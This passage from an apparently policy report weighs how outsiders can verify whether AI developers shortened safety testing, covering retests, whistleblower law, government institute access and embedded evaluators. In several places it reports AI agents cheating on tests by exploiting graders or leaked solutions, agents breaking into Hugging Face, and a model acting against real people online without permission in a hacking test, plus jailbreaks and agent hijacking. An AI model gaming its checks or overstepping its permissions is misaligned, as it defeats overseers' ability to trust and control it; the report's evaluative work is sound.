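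Even a gap too large for chance can have an innocent cause, and small changes in a prompt are often enough to produce it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 leading models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Stricter warnings reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more when warned. If the developer in the example had used a stern prompt and the outsiders a neutral one, that alone could explain the difference. Settings also affect results. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models did better with reasoning turned off.

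The developer may have updated the model after writing its system card. Unless it can prove that the tested and released versions match, outsiders cannot tell a false report from an accurate report about an older version. Safeguards can also make outsiders' results better or worse than the developer's. The developer may have tested the whole product, including its filters, while outsiders tested the bare model and found more failures. If the developer added filters after its own tests, outsiders will find fewer failures than the system card reports, even though the underlying model is no better.

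Testers may also count failures differently. Staff at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, use an AI monitor to look for cheating in their test records. They treat its counts as lower bounds because it can miss cases. A developer whose staff read every record might report a higher rate for the same behaviour.

### From test results to testing effort

Even if the outsiders rule out all of these explanations and the model really does fail 6 percent of the time, they still do not know that the developer shortened its tests. A long test can find a flaw that the developer cannot fix or decides to accept. OpenAI's retest found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much easier to jailbreak than its reasoning models, but OpenAI had already tested for this weakness, reported it in its own system cards and released the models anyway.

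A good result is also weak evidence of long testing. In one test of whether models follow their instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations in which people had tried to break OpenAI's own models. Claude did very well, which OpenAI had expected because nobody had designed the attacks with Claude in mind. Training can also matter more than testing. During the July 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some of them looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. By December, OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. It may have tested its newer models for longer or found a better way to train them.

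A model can also get a good score by cheating. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its test records and found agents that had used leaked solutions or exploited the grader.

Some invented numbers show how little a rival learns. Suppose half of all developers shorten their tests. Outsiders get poor results for 30 percent of the models with shortened tests and for 20 percent of the others. After a poor result, the probability that the developer cut its testing rises from 50 to 60 percent, because

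0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6

After a good result, the probability that the rival shortened its testing falls only to about 47 percent. A poor result would be stronger evidence if such results were rare among carefully tested models, but nobody has measured how often they occur. If a competitor clause let a developer relax its safeguards on a 60 percent suspicion, the developer would be wrong about its rival in four cases out of ten.

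Retesting is most useful for checking a specific claim. If a developer reports in its system card that experts attacked the model in 20 languages without success, and outsiders break it in one of those languages within an hour, the developer probably tested that language badly or not at all. This is evidence about the coverage of the tests, but it does not show how much time, staff or compute the developer used for the rest of them.

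All of this evidence comes after release. OpenAI and Anthropic published their results on 27 August 2025, when o3 had been available for 19 weeks. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* noted that both companies had already released newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Gray Swan launched its tracker sooner, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. But a developer that had gained a month of sales by cutting its tests would already have had two weeks of those sales by then. Outsiders also cannot retest a model that only the developer's employees can use.

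## The 2026 OpenAI dismissals and protection for insiders who report

Outsiders can retest a model to learn how it behaves, but the developer's staff know how they tested it. The person in charge of the biology tests remembers whether the outside experts took part, and whoever moved the launch date usually knows why. Staff also know when their colleagues began to rely on a model internally. A rival benefits only if this information becomes known through the press, a resignation or a report to a regulator, and the employee who discloses it may lose their job.

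### The three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe.

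OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press report in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct with several violations. OpenAI did not publish the details or link the firings to METR or Hugging Face.

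Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from what he shared and kept his managers informed. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about the difficulty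 of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

The two sides disagree most directly about the rules. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the three "violated clear policies". According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing the policies during the Hugging Face investigation, because nobody had run an investigation like it before. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break an information rule in good faith, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against someone it finds inconvenient. Outsiders can't judge without the policies and the messages, which they don't have.

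The letter does not allege that OpenAI skipped any safety tests, so a rival would learn almost nothing from this dispute about whether OpenAI had shortened its testing. The dismissals matter more for their effect on future insiders. Korbak and colleagues write that everyone at OpenAI now has to guess "where the line is". They also feared that the company would use the firings as a reason to stop working with METR. OpenAI has not done so, and in November it named METR as one of its embedded assessors. But evaluators inside a company depend on employees who answer questions freely, and if employees become more guarded, nobody outside the company will be able to measure how much information the evaluators lose.

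Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, published in Fortune, that for now the AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly too strong for an incident with a victim. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, whereas a skipped test has no victim who could notice it.

OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, officially for leaking a memo to outside researchers. According to his account, as relayed in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, the company told him it would only have warned him if he had not also written a memo about its security. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch, and gave an unrelated reason that she disputes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right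 On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation.

### What people disclose when they leave

Resignations have so far revealed little about testing. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he accused them of "gambling with our lives". Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". Robinson must have known a good deal about how OpenAI tested its models, but his comment about culture included no dates, hours or list of omitted tests that a rival could check.

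A New York Times story of 29 September, which Lau and colleagues summarise, came closer. It reported that staff had warned OpenAI's leaders that the company supervised its model tests poorly, and that the leaders set the warnings aside to avoid delaying releases. If accurate, this is evidence of motive, which retesting cannot provide. But it concerns how well OpenAI supervised its tests, not how long they took. As with the o3 leak, a rival cannot question the sources.

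Contracts can also keep people quiet after they leave. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter about broad confidentiality agreements. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

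### The legal channels

SB 53 added California's protections to the state's Labor Code as sections 1107 to 1107.2. The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate on 15 May 2025. The table compares the two laws with the bill. Its entries on recipients and remedies under the bill follow a summary, LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

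| | California (SB 53) | European Union | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others who learned of a breach through work | Employees; a later version adds contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act, including acts that defeat its purpose | Violations of law, security weaknesses, and substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security |
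| To whom | The Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The company, national authorities or the AI Office; the public in limited cases | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer |
| What protects them | A right to sue, with legal fees if they win | A ban on retaliation, and secrecy about their identity | Reinstatement and double back pay |

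Suppose an employee in San Francisco learns that managers have cancelled half of the cybersecurity tests. SB 53 covers her if risk assessment is part of her job. It does not cover the product manager who moved the launch date or a contractor who was due to run the tests, although either may know more than she does. California's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. A large developer must also let her report anonymously inside the company and send her monthly updates. If the company fires her, she must show that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway.

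SB 53 does not include outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. If an employee told METR about cancelled safety tests, the act would not protect her, though it might if she sent the same information to the Attorney General. Korbak's dispute with OpenAI is about this kind of contact with evaluators. The omission is becoming more important because developers now invite evaluators in to question employees.

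The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Insiders can report anonymously in any official EU language, and officials can ask follow-up questions through an encrypted mailbox without learning the insider's identity. Protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026, under the Act's original timetable. If the authorities do not act, usually within three months, the insider can go to the press and remain protected. An employee in San Francisco can also use the tool, but this protection takes effect through the employment laws of EU member states, which would probably not help her in a Californian court.

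As of June 2026, the federal bill had not advanced since the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, according to LegisLetter. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The draft Great American AI Act contains its own protections. All of these were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them in late August. Grassley argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI workers from making disclosures, and 22 groups had written in support of his bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

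### When shortening a test is legal

An employee with solid proof that her company shortened its testing may still have no protection. Suppose the company planned 20 days of expert testing and stopped after five. She may report this as a violation of SB 53 if the company's published framework promised the 20 days, but probably not if it promised only "appropriate" testing.

She could still rely on the provision about danger. Sayidali and colleagues object that this provision is too narrow because it covers only risks that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. They prefer the federal bill's standard of "substantial and specific" danger, which has applied to federal employees for decades and which courts have not read as requiring a catastrophe. They add that most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of legal violations.

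The federal standard would help an employee whose test had found something alarming more than one whose test was cancelled. Without results, the second employee can say that a danger might exist but may not be able to name a specific one. A law aimed at this problem would protect reports that a developer had departed from the testing it described to the public or to a regulator, whether or not anyone could identify a resulting danger. European law comes nearest to this because the directive covers acts that defeat the purpose of the rules as well as plain violations. An insider could therefore argue that a ten-day test qualifies, even though the Code of Practice gives 20 business days only as an example.

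Older and broader laws may also apply. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. The case is about how OpenAI contained models during tests, not how long it tested them. But if a court agrees that such misleading assurances are unlawful, employees who report them will have a stronger claim to protection.

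### How well insiders work as a check

Insiders can explain why a developer shortened its testing, which the other checks in the AI industry mostly cannot. For example, an employee may have read a message saying "skip the fine-tuning tests, Google launches on Tuesday", a reason that a competitor could not infer from the dates. The employee may also learn this before the release, when a regulator could still act. Insider reporting costs little because it needs no on-site inspectors or special hardware.

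It may not take many talkative employees to deter a developer. In the earlier example, with a gain of 100 and a loss of 300, cutting tests stopped paying once the chance of exposure passed one third. Suppose 20 people know about a cut, and each has a probability q of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

p = 1 − (1 − q)^20

If each employee has only a 2 percent chance of reporting (q), p is 33 percent, almost exactly the break-even point. If news of a dismissal halved q, p would fall to 18 percent and shortening the tests would again be worth the risk. A developer could also lower p by telling fewer people. If only five people knew and q were 2 percent, p would be 10 percent. These figures are probably too high, because colleagues share the same managers and fears and so tend to stay silent together. The formula also assumes that the regulator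 believes the report and proves it.

Insiders' silence is therefore weak evidence that a developer did all its testing. Insiders also report only what troubles them, which may be a model's architecture or the company's direction rather than its testing, and a competitor cannot ask them for a table of staff hours spent on testing.

Some reports will be mistaken or malicious. If an honest developer has 1,000 employees, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of filing a false report about a given release, at least one false report will arrive for about 10 percent of releases. A regulator who waited for two reports before acting would reduce this to about 0.5 percent, but would also reduce the chance of catching the cut in testing in the 20-person example from 33 percent to 6 percent. The regulator would do better to treat a single report as a reason to pull the test logs and payroll for particular weeks,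 because the accusation would then rest on records and the reporter's motives would matter less.

An insider's motives still deserve some attention, because safety researchers move between competitors. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before OpenAI, and Coxon had worked at both. A former employee's report may still be true, but a company could encourage a new recruit to file a damaging report about their old employer.

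Insider reporting works least well when one country is trying to verify safety testing in another. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security. An engineer in Beijing who told American officials that a laboratory had skipped its cybersecurity tests could go to prison. A few Soviet defectors took similar risks, but a verification scheme cannot depend on people doing so. Meanwhile, Chinese officials can read about OpenAI's internal disputes in the American press. China therefore has an advantage in getting information from insiders, though the United States has one in getting it from downloadable weights.

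### Telling a rival about a breach

Neither California nor the EU protects employees who report to a competitor, and those who do so could be sued or prosecuted for disclosing trade secrets. A rival would therefore have to learn of a report from whoever received it. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of reports from covered employees, but only in anonymous and aggregated form. A rival might learn how many reports there were but not which company they concerned, which would not be enough for OpenAI to invoke its competitor clause.

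A regulator could tell rivals more without giving away secrets. After receiving a report, it would compare the developer's records with what the developer had promised, and hear the developer's reply. It would then publish a short form marking "breach", "no breach" or "unresolved" for each of five items: calendar days, staff hours, compute, risks covered and version tested. The form has only 3^5 = 243 possible results, so it carries less than eight bits of information. A competitor could learn that the developer had cut the promised staff hours, but not how many people it employs, what they tested or how the model works.

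The form might still expose the employee, particularly if only four people knew about the cut. Random audits would offer some protection. Suppose employees report 5 percent of releases, and the regulator audits all of those plus a random 20 percent of all releases. Out of 100 releases, it would audit about 24, only five of which employees had reported. A developer that assumed an audit notice meant an employee had reported it would be wrong about four times in five. A developer that knew it had cut its tests would have more reason to suspect a report.

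The rival also has to trust the regulator, and the regulator has to get the records. Developers may refuse even confidential requests unless the law compels them. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic declined to give a committee of the British Parliament the unredacted version of a METR report. In its letter (White, 2026, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*), the company accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy within a week (Byrne, 2026, under the same title).

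## Early access for the British and American government testing institutes

Since 2024, Anthropic has usually let the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) test its new models before release, although it refused to give a committee of the British Parliament the unredacted METR report. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. Each institute tests models from several competing developers, so its staff can compare companies that cannot inspect one another.

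### The agreements

Britain founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and leading developers voluntarily give it early access to their models, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. AISI can tell a developer that a model looks dangerous, but it is not a regulator and cannot stop the release.

MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.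 Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. NIST announced no minimum period of access and no duty to publish results. It also did not list the evaluations, so a competitor cannot look up whether CAISI tested a particular rival's model.

OpenAI has given the fullest public account of what a developer hands over. In September 2025 it described how AISI had attacked the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer, and in GPT-5. AISI received prototypes of the safeguards, model variants without some of them, OpenAI's internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the AI monitor that checks for misuse. Someone retesting the product after release would have had none of this material. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

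### What the tests found

In November 2024, the two institutes published their first joint pre-deployment test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. In one set of tasks, the model had to improve the speed or quality of another AI model. On a scale from 0 (no improvement) to 100 (the best that humans had achieved), it averaged 57, against 48 for the best earlier model in the comparison. The American testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks, most of which worked. Anthropic received the findings before the launch and still had the right to release the model, which it did.

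A month later the institutes reported on OpenAI's o1. The model solved 18 of 40 public hacking exercises (45 percent), compared with 14 (35 percent) for the best earlier model, which is a modest difference on a set of this size.

Neither report gave the number of days the testers had. The institutes described the period only as limited and their findings as preliminary. METR later gave competitors more information about access time when it disclosed that it had 15 days with o3.

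Early access can also help testers after the launch. CAISI had access to ChatGPT Agent before its release in July 2025, used that time to learn how the system worked, and then attacked the public version. It found two security flaws that, combined with a known way of hijacking AI agents, let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Counting only the days before release would leave out the attacks on the public version, which were the most useful part of this test.

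### The American framework for hacking tests

In August 2026 the US government completed a separate, voluntary framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. President Trump had ordered it on 2 June in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, several agencies develop a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

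The American executive order sets a maximum of 30 days for government access, so a developer that offered three days would still comply. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A 30-day period contains 20 to 22 weekdays, so the longest American window is about equal to the 20 business days that the EU Code of Practice gives as a suitable minimum. The American window closes earlier, however, because it ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

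The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval before release, but the administration has found other ways to hold models back. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story from July, reports that officials had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases. In June the government had also imposed temporary export restrictions that kept foreign users away from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government can therefore delay a release, but it has used this influence over security concerns. As far as anyone has reported, it has not used it because a developer's testing was too short.

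Competitors know little about how the framework operates, and small ones cannot tell what their larger rivals have agreed to do. A White House official told reporters that the agencies had met their deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But the government had still not released the document on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). Staff from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reportedly joined talks about putting the framework into practice. The White House did not confirm that any of them had agreed to submit a model (CADE Project, *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*). Large developers had read the rules, but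 most developers of open-source models had not (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects instead that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu would use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. This would probably make the results more accurate, but it would do little to reassure a foreign competitor, because these centres work for the Pentagon and the results would stay classified.

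### The request to withhold models from AISI

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for cybersecurity work, to approved partners only on 1 September 2026. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time, while giving access to similar American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad.

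Politico published an explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and defended the policy by saying, "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

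The dispute was brief. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer questions about the reversal. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) notes that the Telegraph credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Butcher describes the original message as an order, whereas Politico called it a request. The result for AISI was the same either way, since Anthropic appears to have complied.

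The official's reason has some merit, since a government that expects a new model to find flaws in its computers will want to repair them before anyone else, including allies, gets the model. But putting one country's tests first can use up all the time available for another's. Suppose a developer gives the US government a model 30 days before its partners are due to receive it. AISI has 20 days left if the American tests take 10, but none if they take 30, even though nobody has formally refused it access.

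AISI had done nothing to lose its access, and Anthropic had worked with it for two years, but the access also depended on the government of the developer's home country. A check shared between countries therefore needs that government's consent as well as the developer's. Britain regained its access through a friendly minister's lobbying. A Chinese institute seeking to test American models, or an American one seeking early access to Chinese models, could hardly expect the same help.

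### What a competitor could learn

Staff at an institute know when each developer handed over its model, how many requests they could send, whether they received a version without safeguards, and how quickly the developer's engineers answered questions. They would notice if one company gave them 25 days and another gave them four. This information could be very useful to a competitor, but the institutes usually agree to keep it confidential. The American order, for example, makes nondisclosure terms part of the arrangement.

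The institutes would still not know how much testing the developer's own staff had done, because they do not observe that work. A company could give AISI a month with a model while its own biology team did nothing. If the testers reach the model over an internet connection, they also cannot compute a fingerprint of its weights, so they have to accept the developer's word about which checkpoint they are testing.

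AISI has compared competitors by name at least once, though only on their models' behaviour. After noticing on 28 July 2026 that data was leaving one of its test systems, it reviewed 122 runs of a single hacking exercise with models from several developers. In 10 runs, an AI agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it accepted that its set-up was partly responsible. It found no evidence that the actions had caused real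 harm.

If an institute can publish this about two named companies, it could presumably publish how many days of access each one gave. It might do so with a short list of the developers that met a standard, such as 20 business days with a version that had no safeguards. Competitors would then draw conclusions from a missing name. Suppose half of all developers cut their testing short. Of the careful ones, 90 percent meet the institute's standard, and of the others, 40 percent do. The probability that a developer missing from the list had cut its testing would be

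0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86

This inference would be much weaker if a government blocked access without disclosing it. If it stopped half of all submissions at random, 55 percent of careful developers and 80 percent of other developers would be missing from the list, and the probability that a missing developer was not careful would fall from 86 to 59 percent. Something like this happened in September. For more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out, the public did not know about the White House's request, and a competitor could easily have concluded that Anthropic had something to hide.

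### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The members have run joint exercises to check whether different institutes get the same results from the same test. In the first, in 2024, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1. For the second, they translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and human reviewers had to correct some of the automated grading. In a third, in July 2025, they examined whether AI agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and how to measure the agents'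 hacking skills.

These exercises make it harder to attribute a surprising retest result to prompts or settings. If Japanese and British testers have already agreed on a method, neither can easily dismiss the other's result. But the models in the first two exercises had downloadable weights, so the testers did not need a developer to give them access. Network members have no duty to share early access with one another, and membership did not protect Britain in September.

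### Institutes as go-betweens

The main argument for using the institutes as go-betweens for rivals is that they can protect secrets. A developer that would never show a competitor its unreleased model may show it to officials who sell no AI products and face penalties for leaking. Some of these officials also have the security clearances needed to judge whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons are correct. Private testers rarely have the knowledge to do this. Because an institute tests many developers' models, it can also tell how much testing time is normal. METR could report that its time with o3 was short, but only an organization that works with the whole industry can say whether OpenAI gave testers less time than Google did.

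However, the institutes depend on developers' goodwill as much as METR does, and an institute that publicly criticised a developer for giving it only four days to test a model might get no access to the next one.

Competitors in other countries have another reason for distrust. NIST lists understanding "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of CAISI's agreements. When CAISI tested the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and found them behind American ones in ability and security, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the result as proof of American dominance. Even if CAISI's measurements were accurate, a Chinese company would be unwise to give its unreleased models to an institute that assesses international competition for the American government, and an American company would have the same reason to distrust a Chinese institute. Singapore,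 which has led some of the network's exercises and has good relations with both countries, might be easier for the companies to accept, if the two governments agreed to it.

Developers also have to consider the institutes' security. The July incident began with a model acting on the live internet from a British government test system. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests, but a developer could reasonably cite the incident as a reason to limit what it hands over.

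Staff are also scarce. AISI's budget was about £66 million a year in 2025, while Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. If five developers each release six models a year, and each model needs one team for 20 business days, an institute has 600 team-days of work a year. A team works about 250 days a year, so three teams could just about manage if the releases were evenly spaced. But releases tend to bunch because developers respond to each other's launches. If four models arrive in the same week, one has to wait, and its developer may release it before anyone has tested it properly. A competitor who later learned that AISI had spent only five days on that model would need to know whether this was because the developer rushed the release or because AISI had no team free.

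## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and auditors under the White House accord

Testers at a government institute can measure what a model does but may not learn how its developer tested it. To find out whether a company dropped its biology tests, someone has to read its plans and computer logs and question the people who should have run the tests. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders do some of this as embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

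Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external testers should work inside AI companies. Until recently, outsiders often examined only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Those tests could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, which nobody can examine through an API. Apollo does this kind of evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about procedures is hard to dispute.

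### Anthropic's commitment

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company host embedded evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to do so whatever its competitors did (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks on behalf of regulators. A promise to run certain tests before release is a safety commitment, so checking for skipped tests is, in principle, part of the evaluators' job.

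According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company has started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic shows the evaluators safety information it considers too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish, and they publish their conclusions and whatever evidence they can.

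Anthropic gave METR's six-member team company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The team can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

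METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment it published in November. It did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also has other funding, with commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could charge a fee and still meet that standard, because one client provides little of its income.

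### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed

METR's November assessment covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not how well the company tests its models. But it is the best example so far of what outsiders can learn from inside a leading developer.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they also saw employee surveys and performance data for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the models themselves. Anthropic announced employee-like access after nine of the eleven weeks had passed, so the assessment was only a partial trial of that arrangement.

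METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference was either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

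A developer whose models improve twice as fast gives up twice as much progress for every week it delays a release, so it has more to gain from shortening its tests.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic therefore wanted to keep the evidence from competitors specifically. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and state whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

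Redactions can be much lighter on other subjects. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to study the risk that AI agents would act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A company's research speed is probably among the most sensitive things an evaluator could study. Test dates and staff hours should be easier to publish than research speed, but compute figures would not be.

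### The August risk report

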